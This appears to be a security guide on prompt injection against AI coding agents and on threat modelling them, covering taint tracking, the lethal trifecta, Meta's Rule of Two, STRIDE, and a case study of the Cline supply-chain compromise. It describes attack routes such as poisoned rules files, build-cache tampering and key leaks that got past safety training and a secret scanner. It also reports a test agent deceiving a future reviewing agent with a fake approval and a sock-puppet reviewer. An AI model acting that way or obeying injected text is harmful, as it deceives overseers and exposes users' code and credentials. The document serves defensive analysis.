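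An attack is harder to contain if it continues after the developer closes the agent. Attackers can achieve this by changing a file that the agent or the computer will load later. Flatt Security's *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* describes a command that Claude Code treated as read-only, although it could add a line to the developer's shell start-up file. The shell would then run the attacker's command whenever the developer opened a new terminal, even if Claude Code was not running.

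The agent's own settings are another target. Adversa AI followed TrustFall with an attack called SymJack, in which the developer approves what looks like an ordinary file copy. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, redirects the copy into the agent's settings. Checking the project's settings before the session would not reveal the attack, because they contain nothing suspicious at that point.

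Attackers have combined several such changes in a worm, a program that spreads by itself. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a rules file that told agents to run a setup script, an editor task that ran the script when someone opened the folder, and an altered test command that also ran it. A model might have refused the instruction in the rules file, but the editor task needed no agent. A developer could copy the repository safely, but opening it in the editor would run the script.

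Instructions can also pass from one agent to another. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security found this problem in a workflow that used Codex to look for duplicate issues. An attacker could get the first run to create a file that influenced a second agent. OpenAI has fixed the workflow, but Novee found more than 100 public repositories with configurations similar to those it had attacked. The compromise of Cline also passed from one automated job to another through stored files.

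Ordinary documents can carry instructions in the same way. Willison describes work by Håkon Måløy, who hid instructions in a Word document that someone later used as source material for Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot could copy the instructions into the document it was drafting. If a colleague then used that document as a source, the instructions could spread again without the original file. Microsoft had 144 days before Måløy published, but had found no fix that covered the whole class of attack.

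### False results

Måløy's hidden instructions could also change the document Copilot was drafting. If the document were a budget, the attacker might alter one figure, and the reader would probably blame the colleague who sent it. The company could pay the wrong amount even though nobody had stolen a file or run a command.

False results are dangerous because the recipient often has more authority than the agent. A review agent may not have permission to publish code, but it can falsely report that a change is safe, and a maintainer who trusts the report may publish the change. The agent needs only permission to write a comment, which a company might reasonably consider harmless.

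In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute recorded an attempt by an AI agent to exploit this during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. By Willison's account, the agent had internet access and opened a malicious pull request on a real project that it had apparently mistaken for part of the test. It left a fake message telling the next AI agent that the pull request was approved and waiting to be merged. It also used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. An outsider tested the code and publicly warned that it contained malware, and the attempt failed.

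Other software may check requests less carefully than that outsider. Attackers gained access to high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link a new email address to each account. Willison thinks this hardly counts as prompt injection, because the attackers simply asked. The chatbot could take a user through the entire account recovery process, so if it accepted a false claim, an attacker could take over the account.

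The AI Now Institute advises safety-critical organisations not to let an agent read untrusted data if the agent's output informs safety decisions or enters an automated pipeline that doesn't sanitise it. Sanitising works well for output with a fixed format, because a program can reject a price that contains letters, or a command where it expected a date. But the program can't check whether a sentence like "This change is safe to merge" is true.

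### What makes the damage large

Attacks that follow the same path can cause very different amounts of damage, depending largely on the agent's permissions. An agent usually has all of the user's permissions, not just the ones its task requires. In 0DIN's demonstration, the developer wanted to set up one project, but the attacker could use everything in the developer's account, including any cloud and GitHub keys in the environment. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that one injected instruction can turn an agent against its operator when a single process combines untrusted data, command execution and sensitive access. He thinks AI can still be useful for defence if companies separate these powers.

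One credential may also give an agent access to many more projects than the one it is working on. Noma Security found an example in GitHub's Agentic Workflows and disclosed it in July 2026 under the name GitLost. Cross reports in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (2026) that the vulnerable workflow could read every public and private repository in the organisation. An outsider could obtain code from a private repository by opening an issue in a public one. If the workflow had been able to read only the public repository, the same injection would have revealed nothing private. CodeRabbit's key was a more extreme case because it also gave access to other companies' repositories.

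*Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) reports on two real campaigns, Gheist and Testmetest, in which attackers used stolen developer credentials to take more secrets and compromise workflows. AI agents can leak the same kind of credential, though the report doesn't show that they leaked the original ones in these campaigns.

Persistence gives an attack more chances to succeed. If an injection works in 5% of sessions and is in a rules file that the agent loads in 40 independent sessions, it has an 87% chance of working at least once. Persistence also makes recovery harder. An attacker with access to the developer's machine can add their own login key, which will still work after the company has replaced every credential it knows was stolen.

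The longer a compromise goes unnoticed, the more time the attacker has to use what they have taken. The developer in 0DIN's demonstration saw only two lines of output, which said that the platform was initialising and the environment was ready. In TrustFall, the hostile helper started before the first visible Claude prompt, so a clean log from the agent doesn't rule out a compromise. Adversa AI therefore recommends replacing any credentials that were within reach when Claude Code ran on outside repositories without the recommended restrictions. Exposure can also continue after discovery. Amiet found the same AWS key on Qodo's server months after he had first reported it.

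An attacker's opportunity to tamper with code is reach multiplied by delay. A stolen key that can change 200 repositories and works for 30 days gives the attacker 6,000 repository-days. A token that can change five repositories and expires after an hour gives about 0.2. Short expiry does less to limit theft, because an hour is plenty of time to copy five repositories.

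## How do you threat-model a tool before granting it powers or secrets?

In Zenity's attack on Cursor, a stranger's email reached the agent through Zendesk and Jira. An analyst could have drawn that route on paper beforehand, because every connection on it appeared in somebody's settings. Threat modelling before a tool has any powers is cheaper than doing it afterwards, since removing a route may only take a changed setting. The method has eight steps:

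1. State the task, and decide whether it needs an LLM.
2. Draw the data flow, with every system the tool reads from or writes to.
3. List every source and mark it controlled or uncontrolled.
4. List every sink, and all the sensitive data within the tool's reach.
5. Propagate taint from the uncontrolled sources to everything they can influence.
6. Examine each path from an uncontrolled source to a sink.
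7. Remove the path, narrow it, or accept it in writing.
8. Repeat the analysis when a tool, connector or setting changes.

### Working through an example

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to keep one project's packages up to date. Every week the agent would find outdated packages, read their release notes, adapt the project's code, run the tests and open a pull request. The developer proposing this wants to run the agent on the company's build server, which already has the necessary credentials.

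Hamiel suggests deciding whether a task needs an LLM by asking what harm failure or manipulation could cause, what the LLM adds that the application couldn't do before, and which functions it performs better than other methods. He recommends dividing the work into steps and using an LLM only for those that need one. In the package-update example, an ordinary script can find outdated packages, download updates and run the tests, so only reading the release notes and adapting the code require a model.

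Writing the task down also limits what the agent may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing contracts is not part of its job. No attacker is involved, and a check on permissions alone would let the payment through.

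The data-flow diagram should include the people who read the tool's output and any program that acts on project files without going through the model. At CodeRabbit, Rubocop ran hostile code regardless of the model's output. An analyst will miss that kind of attack if the diagram shows every route passing through the model.

The answers to the inventory's three questions (who can write to a source, who reviews it and what flows into it from elsewhere) determine which sources are uncontrolled. The release notes and the packages' code are uncontrolled, and so is the rules file, because a package can rewrite it during a build. The project's own code is controlled if a second person reviews every change.

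Sinks are harder to list because many don't look like tools. Lynch and Harang include saved memory, database entries, content logs and whatever appears on the user's screen. One of their cases is PandasAI, a library that answers questions about tables of data. It worked by generating Python code and running it on the host computer, so a hostile prompt could run an attacker's code there. A person can also be a sink. In another example, a hostile email leads Microsoft's Copilot to ask an employee with a payroll question for a username and password.

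NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* counts an action as sensitive if it needs the user's delegated authority, such as a purchase or an email, or if it changes a physical system. The list of sensitive data should cover everything the agent can read, whether or not the task requires it. As Lynch and Harang put it, "If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it". On the build server, the list would include the project's source code, a GitHub token for all the company's repositories, and a cloud key that deploys the finished product.

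The example has three uncontrolled sources (release notes, package code and the rules file) and five sinks (shell commands, package installation, network requests, pushes to a repository and the text of the pull request). That makes 15 pairs to examine. The table shows four of them, with a possible decision for each.

| Path | Possible harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes to a shell command | The agent uses the cloud key to deploy an attacker's code | Remove the key from the machine |
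| Package code to a network request | The package sends out source code during the tests | Run the tests without network access |
| Release notes to a repository push | The agent changes other projects | Narrow the token to one repository, without permission to merge |
| Release notes to the pull request's text | The agent falsely reports that an upgrade is safe | Accept, on condition that a reviewer reads the code itself |

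OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can do before another independent decision. As proposed, the tool could at worst deploy an attacker's code to customers. After the changes in the table, it could at worst open a bad pull request that waits for a reviewer.

A written acceptance should record who accepted the risk, why, and what changes would require another review. OpenAI similarly recommends naming accountable owners and recording clear triggers for another review. Suppose six months later somebody lets the agent read customer tickets to see which packages cause complaints. This adds one source but five new source-sink pairs, because a ticket's text can influence all five sinks. Turning on auto-run adds no sources or sinks, but it removes an approval that earlier decisions may have relied on.

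For larger deployments, OpenAI suggests first modelling components separately, starting with credentials, the machine the agent runs on, the points where software grants access, and the tools. Someone then has to combine the results, because an attack can cross several components that each look safe alone.

### Why one document taints the rest of a session

The rule for propagating taint is that an output is tainted if any item in the context that produced it is tainted. If the model produces output o from a context C, and taint is 1 for a tainted item and 0 for a clean one, then:

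taint(o) = max { taint(x) : x ∈ C }

A tool's result is tainted if it comes from an uncontrolled source. It is also tainted if the tool call came from tainted output, since an attacker may have chosen what the tool did. NVIDIA applies the same principle to whole systems, which Lynch and Harang summarize as "Once tainted, always untrusted". After untrusted data enters a system, NVIDIA treats every later model, tool and output as untrusted.

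Suppose the package agent works for 30 steps, and the release notes enter its context after step 4. The notes help produce the output of step 5, so that output is tainted. The software adds it to the context, which taints step 6 as well. Even if the software deletes the notes after step 10, the tainted outputs of steps 5 to 10 remain in the context, so steps 11 to 30 are also tainted.

Many agents summarise a long conversation to free space in the context window. A summary of a tainted context is also tainted. According to a passage that Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog that October, a summary includes the injection, but clearing the conversation to remove it loses all the context.

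A new session starts clean only if everything the software loads into it is clean. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* lists several places where hostile text can persist, including a user's saved memory, databases that several users share, and an agent's own plan. The taint mark therefore has to follow data into files and databases.

A tainted session isn't necessarily compromised. Nearly all release notes are harmless, and most tainted sessions will end with a useful pull request. The rule is strict because nobody can tell from an output which parts of the context influenced it. A security team can use the mark to decide in advance what a session may do after it has read a stranger's text, but not to pick out the sessions where an attack occurred, because the rule taints almost every long session of a coding agent.

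The rule also makes it possible to analyse an agent that loops. NVIDIA calls taint tracing "almost intractable" for such agents in the general case, because untrusted data can spread to any later component. But if the analyst assumes that one tainted item taints the whole session, the order of the steps no longer matters, and the package agent needs 15 checks. However, the analyst must then treat many harmless sequences as dangerous.

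Something outside the model has to remove taint, such as a person who reads a short text in full or a program that rejects anything that doesn't match a fixed format. For example, if a model sorts tickets into three categories and a program discards every other answer, an attacker can't pass a command through the program but can still influence which category a ticket gets.

Rehberger's attack on Claude Code shows why tracking influence is better than tracking hostile instructions. The agent obeyed no hostile instruction, but it had downloaded the attacker's files from a web page, so the session was already tainted and the rule would have flagged the command. It would have missed the helper programs in TrustFall, which started before the model produced any output. An analyst would find those only on the data-flow drawing.

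### Hamiel's Refrain, Restrict, Trap

Few companies will examine every pair for each product a developer wants to try. Several researchers have published shorter tests, which are useful for quick decisions as long as people know what the tests leave out.

Hamiel's 2023 test is Refrain, Restrict, Trap. Refrain means avoiding the use of an LLM for an application, or for the parts that don't need one. Restrict means limiting the tool's permissions, the untrusted data it takes in and its freedom to act on its own. Hamiel also asks how many people a single run can affect, because an injection that deletes a whole company's email is far worse than one that deletes a single user's. Trap means putting rules around the model to check its input and output, for example by limiting their length or removing certain text.

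This is the only one of the short tests that starts by asking whether the company needs an LLM at all. Hamiel points out that not using one is the only guaranteed way to avoid prompt injection. The test's weakest part is trapping, which he calls incredibly hard to get right. Strict rules can also drive users away.

The test helps less once a company has decided to use a coding agent. Hamiel advised developers to avoid highly automated systems that act without a person, but many companies now buy coding agents to do exactly that. He intended the test as a start and excluded misinformation, so a team that followed it could still overlook the package agent's false report that an upgrade is safe.

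### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it out. He advises users who combine tools from different sources to avoid giving an agent all three.

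He particularly warns users of MCP, which makes it easy to connect tools from many sources. A vendor can close a leak in its own product, but it can't control what a customer connects to it. A user might add one server that reads private documents, another that fetches web pages and a third that sends messages. The user's agent then has the full combination, even though no single server does. GitHub's MCP server had all three capabilities by itself, since it could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests.

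The trifecta is easy to remember and takes a few minutes to apply, but it covers only data theft. An agent that reads public issues and can shut down the company's servers passes the test if it has no access to private data and no way to send anything out, even though a hostile issue could take the company offline. Willison acknowledges this gap in a November 2025 post from his series *Prompt injection* and says that some of the risks the trifecta leaves out are even nastier.

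Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI released in June 2026, has the same limit. It restricts outbound network requests, which makes it harder for an attacker to receive stolen data. But OpenAI warns, in documentation that Willison quotes, that injected text can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour or the accuracy of its answer.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover harmful actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

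- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three for a task and can't start a new session, it should not run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable way to check them.

Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant that can read a user's inbox and send replies. The assistant could process email only from trusted senders, which removes [A]. It could run in a test environment without real data, which removes [B]. Or it could send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which limits [C]. All three designs stop a spam email from forwarding the inbox to an attacker, but some leave the assistant much less useful than others.

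Meta's example for programmers is an agent that runs code across a company's internal systems with little human involvement. It has [B] and [C], so Meta proposes filtering everything it reads by author. This is hard to do, because the filter would have to detect that an internal error report contains a website visitor's text, and that a package created today's rules file.

Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled each combination of two properties as "safe". He argued that an agent with [A] and [C] can do harm even without access to sensitive data or private systems. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, not just private ones, so an agent without [B] can only change things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

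Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the result depend on how an analyst interprets "sensitive". On his reading, the agent that can shut down servers has [B], so it fails the test. An analyst who takes [B] to mean confidential data would pass the agent. Listing every sink before applying the rule makes that mistake less likely, because the analyst then has to consider the servers by name.

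Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. It could start by browsing the internet with [A] and [C], then make a one-way switch that gives it access to internal systems and removes its ability to communicate. Under the taint rule, the agent keeps [A] for the rest of the session because its context still contains text from the internet, so the switch must remove all of [C]. If the agent can still write a file that another agent will read, the attack can continue through that second agent.

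Meta says the rule supplements established principles such as limiting permissions, and that a design which satisfies it can still fail, for example if a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't cover less severe results of an injection, such as a false answer. Willison still considered it the best practical advice available in November 2025.

### NVIDIA's autonomy levels

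NVIDIA classifies systems by how much freedom the model has to decide what happens next.

| Level | What happens after a request | NVIDIA's example | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One call to one model | A service that hosts a model | Ordinary security for programming interfaces |
| 1 | Several calls in a fixed order | A drug-screening pipeline | Trace the data by hand and arrange the steps to keep untrusted data away from sensitive tools |
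| 2 | The model chooses between branches at fixed points | A search tool for company documents | List the data flows, then isolate or sanitise untrusted data and consider manual approval |
| 3 | The model decides freely which tools to call and when to stop | An agent that operates a computer | Trace taint while the system runs, sanitise untrusted data and consider manual approval |

A system at a higher autonomy level is harder to predict, but not necessarily more dangerous. NVIDIA attributes most of the danger to the tools. A level 3 agent without sensitive tools can be fairly safe if someone checks its output before using it, and a sensitive tool in a level 1 system can be safe if the designer keeps untrusted data away from it. NVIDIA therefore assesses autonomy and tools separately, and calls for further analysis when a complex system has sensitive tools.

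The level number alone can mislead a buyer, as NVIDIA's own AI Kill Chain example shows. In it, a hypothetical level 1 application answers questions by searching a database that contains both confidential documents and comments from a public forum. An attacker hides an instruction in a forum comment. When another user asks about the same topic, the application retrieves the comment along with internal documents, and the model puts the documents' contents into a web address. The user's browser loads that address, which sends the contents to the attacker.

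The designer could have found this path easily, since the application runs the same steps in the same order every time. NVIDIA's remedy is to process the forum comments and the internal documents in separate model calls. The call that reads the hostile comment would then have no confidential text to leak. Under the taint rule, the context that holds the internal documents would stay untainted.

Lynch and Harang offer maxims, such as "assume prompt injection", about what to assume of the system that a level describes. They also warn designers to look for what they call the universal antipattern, in which untrusted input reaches a component that an attacker can manipulate, and that component's output goes to a tool. The antipattern is broader than the trifecta because it covers destruction as well as theft. But almost every coding agent matches it, and it doesn't help a company decide which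 of the 15 pairs to fix first.

### Applying STRIDE to a tool that its data can steer

Many companies already use STRIDE, a checklist associated with Microsoft. It stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst diagrams how data flows through the system and considers which of the six threats apply to each part. All six still apply to LLM tools, but there are also some additional questions to consider.

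| Threat | Additional question for an LLM tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Can text pose as the user, a vendor or another agent? | The false error report that resembled Sentry's own advice |
| Tampering (unauthorised changes) | Can anything the agent reads change its instructions, settings or memory? | The package that wrote a new AGENTS.md file |
| Repudiation (denying responsibility) | Can an investigator tell whether the user or a stranger's text prompted an action? | The purchasing agent whose log showed only its trusted identity |
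| Information disclosure | Can any permitted output carry a secret to an outsider? | The credentials that Claude Code posted in a pull request comment |
| Denial of service | Can text keep the agent running, or make it disrupt something? | Repeated actions that interrupt a service or run up costs, which OpenAI's guide lists |
| Elevation of privilege | Can someone use permissions they lack through the agent? | The hostile pull request that exposed other Azure DevOps projects |

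The short tests cover different parts of this list. The trifecta describes one route to information disclosure. The Rule of Two also covers many cases of tampering and elevation of privilege, because it includes a condition on changing state. The tests barely cover repudiation, so a company could pass all of them and still be unable to investigate an attack.

An analyst using STRIDE usually assumes that each part of a system has a fixed job, so adding questions to it isn't enough. A login page may receive hostile input, but its programmers decided what it can do next, whereas an agent's input can influence which action it takes. The analyst therefore has to treat the model, once its context is tainted, as a possible attacker with all the permissions the company has given it. OpenAI similarly recommends treating an agent as an actor within the company, not only as a service that connects to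 a model.

The analyst also has to trace each attack from start to finish. Suppose a hostile pull request leads a review agent to post a key in a comment. An analyst who examined each part separately might record tampering at the context window, elevation of privilege at the shell and information disclosure at the comment box. Each threat could look minor alone, and the analyst could miss that together they let a stranger steal the key by opening a pull request.

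A third addition is a check outside the model. OpenAI recommends tracing each path from low-trust text to a consequential action and identifying the "independent boundary" that limits the effect. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. Company policies for packages and repositories block those changes, and the agent is allowed to propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm doesn't reach production.

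Repository permissions count as such a boundary because they stay the same whatever the model outputs. A system prompt instruction to ignore hostile text would not, because the model reads that instruction along with the hostile text.

OpenAI's guide lists eight kinds of failure to test for, including memory poisoning, supply-chain compromise and tampering with audit records. It recommends using STRIDE and two MITRE catalogues of attack techniques alongside such a list, but says its eight categories are not a formal mapping. A company can therefore keep its existing STRIDE process and add these cases to it.

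### What to do when every useful agent fails

A common objection to these tests is that they rule out most of what people want agents to do. The software practitioner Rob Bowley makes this argument about the trifecta in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, and thinks people don't fully appreciate how much it restricts. He counts source code and customer records as private data, and customers' emails, suppliers' documents and open-source code as untrusted. On those definitions, a coding agent that works on private code, reads open-source packages and has internet access has the full trifecta even without a connected issue tracker.

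The objection is correct about agents that do a whole job in one session with all their permissions. But the tests apply to a session, and a company can divide a job into several. *Agentic AI and Security* gives an example in which a developer needs to fix a problem with Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, and the answer may be on Reddit:

1. The agent examines the codebase and official documentation, then writes a research plan, which the developer reads.
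2. A new session, with access only to web searches, follows the plan and writes up its results, which the developer also reads.
3. The agent returns to the codebase and uses the results to work on a fix.

The session that reads Reddit can't see the company's code, so a hostile post can't trick the session into leaking it. Under the taint rule, loading that session's results into the codebase session would taint the codebase session too, so the developer's reading of the results is as important as the separation. Splitting the task means the attacker's text can reach the codebase session only through one short document, which a person can check in full. If the developer loads the document without reading it, the attacker's text still reaches the codebase. The developer also needs to read the research plan carefully, because it could contain private details that the search session would then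 send out.

Splitting a job into smaller stages takes time, but the article recommends it partly because models work better with less text in the context. It suits jobs with a natural break, such as research followed by repair. It works less well when an agent must alternate between reading outside material and changing code, since each switch needs another check. Meta admits that its rule doesn't fit some uses people want, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

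Recommendations also differ on which capability to remove. *Agentic AI and Security* considers untrusted content probably the simplest for most people to limit, for example with a list of approved sources, and warns that any internet access can leak data. Willison thinks restricting outbound communication is by far the easiest way to keep an LLM system useful. His approach suits the package agent better because the agent must read strangers' release notes to do its job but doesn't need to contact unknown websites. An agent that answers customers' emails has to communicate with outsiders, so its owner may do better to restrict the private data it can reach.

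Some tasks will still fail the analysis after every attempt to split them. The company can then require approval for the dangerous action, accept the risk in writing, or keep the task away from the agent. Someone still has to make that choice, but the analysis gives them a specific attack path and loss to consider.

### Whether threat modelling finds more flaws

No published study appears to have tested whether teams that use the trifecta, the Rule of Two or the eight steps find more flaws than teams that don't. Two studies from 2026 provide indirect evidence on this question.

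*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci et al., 2026) compared two threat-modeling tools on deliberately vulnerable applications. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool is based on STRIDE. ThreMoLIA, which the researchers built themselves, uses an LLM and adds catalogues of threats to AI systems. Both tools received only diagrams and descriptions at first, and ThreMoLIA received more of the project's documentation in later runs. An expert then judged which known flaws the tools' results covered.

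On a practice banking application with 63 known flaws, Microsoft's tool covered 35 and missed all ten flaws in the AI customer-support feature. ThreMoLIA covered 46 from the diagram alone, and 58 when the researchers combined two runs with extra documentation. On a smaller cloud application with seven flaws, Microsoft's tool covered four and ThreMoLIA covered all seven.

The ten missed flaws are good evidence that a standard STRIDE tool needs additions before a company uses it on an LLM product, but they don't explain the whole difference between the tools. Excluding those ten, Microsoft's tool covered 35 of 53 flaws (66%) and ThreMoLIA's combined runs covered 48 (91%). Some of ThreMoLIA's advantage probably came from the LLM or the extra documentation rather than the AI catalogues. The researchers were also testing their own tool on only two applications, and their measure doesn't penalise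 irrelevant threats, so a tool can score well with a long list that wastes a security team's time.

The other study, *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is closer to tracing paths from sources to sinks. Its automated tool looks for paths from an agent's entry points to sensitive operations, then tries to exploit them. It found 44 flaws in five open-source coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. The tool proposed an average of 14 paths per agent, and 63% of them led to a flaw it could trigger. Twelve of the reported issues have received CVE numbers.

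On Langflow, AgentLens found 11 flaws. AgentFuzz, an earlier testing tool, found three, and Agent Audit, which examines code without running the agent, found none that could be validated. This supports tracing complete paths and then testing them, since an attacker may be unable to reach suspicious code. But AgentLens had the agents' source code, which a company buying a commercial product often lacks. Nobody knows how many flaws it missed, because these agents, unlike the practice bank, have no complete list of flaws.

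To test this directly, researchers would give several security teams the same LLM tool with known flaws. Some teams would use their usual process, some a short rule, and some the full method, and the researchers would record the flaws each team found and the hours it spent. Time matters because a company with thirty tools to assess may do better to run a ten-minute test on all of them than to spend a week analyzing two.

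## What would the analysis have said about a real coding tool?

The developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, used a second AI agent to sort the issues that strangers opened on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could reach the credentials for publishing Cline through that second agent. On 17 February 2026, someone used one of those credentials to publish a version the developers hadn't made. The second agent's configuration had been public since December, so an analyst could have applied the eight steps to it before the attack.

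*Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, 2026) describes how Khan found the weakness, and *Post-mortem* (Saoud Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account. The two accounts agree on how the agent was set up and on nearly every date.

### The setup before the attack

GitHub Actions is a service that runs jobs when something happens in a repository. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a job that started Claude Code whenever anyone opened an issue. The agent was supposed to save the maintainers time by examining the issue and writing a first response.

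| Part of the setup | As it stood before the attack |
|---|---|
| Who could start the job | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Uncontrolled inputs | The issue's title and text, web pages, and any package the agent installed |
| Tools | A shell, file reading and editing, file search, web search and web fetching |
| Credentials in the job | A key for Anthropic's models, and a GitHub token that could read the repository and write to issues |
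| Shared with the release process | The build cache |
| Credentials in the nightly release job | Publishing tokens for the VS Code Marketplace, Open VSX and npm |

The GitHub token was fairly restricted, since it didn't let the agent change any code. The weak point was the build cache, which stores files between jobs so that each job doesn't have to download the same packages again. Every job running on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if the job's configuration has no cache settings. Cline's nightly release job, which published a test version, loaded its packages from this cache.

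Khan worked out a route from an issue to the publishing tokens:

1. A stranger opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a package before continuing.
2. The agent installs the package, and a script inside it runs before the agent can inspect it.
3. The script fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, so GitHub deletes older files to make room. The script then saves altered files under the names that the release job expects.
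4. The release job loads the altered files at about 2 a.m. UTC and runs the attacker's code, which can read the publishing tokens.

Khan tested the first two steps on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran his code every time. In a later note, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he stressed that he hadn't tested on Cline's own repository.

Anyone holding the nightly tokens could also publish the production version of Cline. The two marketplaces for editor extensions tie a token to a publisher, and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, tied Cline's token to a package. Cline used the same publisher and the same npm package for both versions. Its production release job required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a token could bypass the job and publish directly.

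### What the records establish

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried to reach Cline three more times, then published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. According to Rizwan, the management page that staff checked showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

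On 10 February, an anonymous emailer told Khan that they held working credentials for Cline. He told Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its credentials. The unauthorised version, 2.3.0, appeared on npm at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February and stayed current for about eight hours. It added only a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline's editor extensions were not affected.

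The theft probably happened earlier. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. Someone had opened it on Cline's real repository on 28 January, with a title much like the ones Khan had used in his tests. Khan's test copy had been public, and Bargury thinks the attacker found it there. The nightly release job then failed between 31 January and 3 February, in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of his own published cache-tampering tool.

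Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown person exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. That can't be quite right, because Cline had removed the vulnerable job by then. The attacker needed only a token on 17 February, one stolen before the removal.

These records are strong circumstantial evidence that the attacker got in through the issue-sorting agent, but they don't prove it. Bargury presents no log of the token leaving the release job. Khan calls the agent the most obvious route without claiming to know, and Rizwan says an attacker could have used it. It is also an inference that the same person opened the issue in January and published the package in February.

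*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. The AI Incident Database includes another company's estimate of 90,000 downloads in a normal week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so the 4,000 downloads look like ordinary traffic. They don't show how many people were affected, since automated builds also download packages.

The official advisory rated the incident low severity. Bargury objects that a breach of this kind is as serious as a breach can be. That rating fits what the attacker delivered, while Bargury is judging what the attacker could have delivered with the same token. Likhith, whose employer sells monitoring for such attacks, also considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent because it has broad access to the machine, but Rizwan says it poses no security risk.

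### Which paths the analysis would have flagged

| Path | Would the method have flagged it? |
|---|---|
| Issue title to the shell | Yes, from the configuration alone |
| Issue title to the network, carrying the Anthropic key | Yes, from the configuration alone |
| Issue title to a misleading reply in Cline's name | Yes, if the analyst listed replies as a sink |
| Issue title to the cache, and from there to the release job | Only if the analyst knew that all main-branch jobs share a cache |
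| Nightly token to an ordinary release | Only if the analyst checked what each token could publish |
| File-reading tool to the Anthropic key, after removing the shell | Probably not |
| Stolen token still valid after its supposed replacement | No |

The first path should have been enough to stop the project. The configuration explicitly let any GitHub user start the job and gave the agent a shell. Rizwan now describes this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Even an analyst who had never heard of cache tampering would have had good reason to remove the shell, and removing it would have blocked the route Khan found.

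The cache matters more if the analyst was inclined to accept the risk. The actual worst result was an attacker's code on the machines of people who used Cline's extension, which had more than five million installs. But the job seemed to contain only one valuable secret, the Anthropic key, and its GitHub token couldn't change code, so an analyst could reasonably have listed a stolen key and a large bill as the worst result. A busy team might have accepted that risk.

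The method requires an analyst to draw every system the job writes to, but the cache appeared nowhere in the job's configuration. Finding it took specialist, up-to-date knowledge of GitHub. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared an overfull cache only once every 24 hours, which made the attack much harder. It then began deleting old files immediately. The analyst is supposed to repeat the analysis when a setting changes, but a team may not notice when its supplier changes one.

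The short tests from the previous section depend on the same knowledge. Because Cline's code is public, an analyst applying the lethal trifecta might have overlooked the key, decided that the agent had no private data, and passed it. The Rule of Two covers sensitive systems, but an analyst would count the cache as one only if they knew what else used it.

Removing the shell would also have left the file-reading tool as a less obvious way to expose keys. Khan advised Cline to limit the agent to reading files and making the GitHub requests it needed. But Microsoft found in April 2026 that the file-reading tool in Anthropic's GitHub job could read the job's environment variables, including the Anthropic key. Anthropic had built a sandbox for the shell, but the file-reading tool ran outside it. Microsoft's test instructions made the agent output the key in a slightly altered form, which got past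 both Claude's safety training and GitHub's secret scanner. Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files in version 2.1.128, on 5 May.

An analyst who assumed that the agent could read everything on its machine would have included the key in the analysis, but one who trusted the sandbox would probably have missed it. Microsoft's researchers had an AI model probe the job from outside for an hour and found nothing. They found the flaw only after giving the model the code.

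The package in the attack seemed to come from Cline's own repository. Snyk explains that a change made in someone's personal copy of a GitHub project can be fetched under the original project's name, even after the copy is deleted. A rule that let the agent install packages only from Cline's repository would therefore not have blocked a stranger's code.

The method would not have caught the failure to revoke the npm token. A threat model redrawn on 10 February would have shown no route from an issue to the token, even though someone already had it. But the analysis might have led Cline to remove the token earlier. Likhith reports that earlier releases of the package had used a short-lived proof of identity from GitHub instead of a stored token. If so, the stored token may have been unnecessary for ordinary releases.

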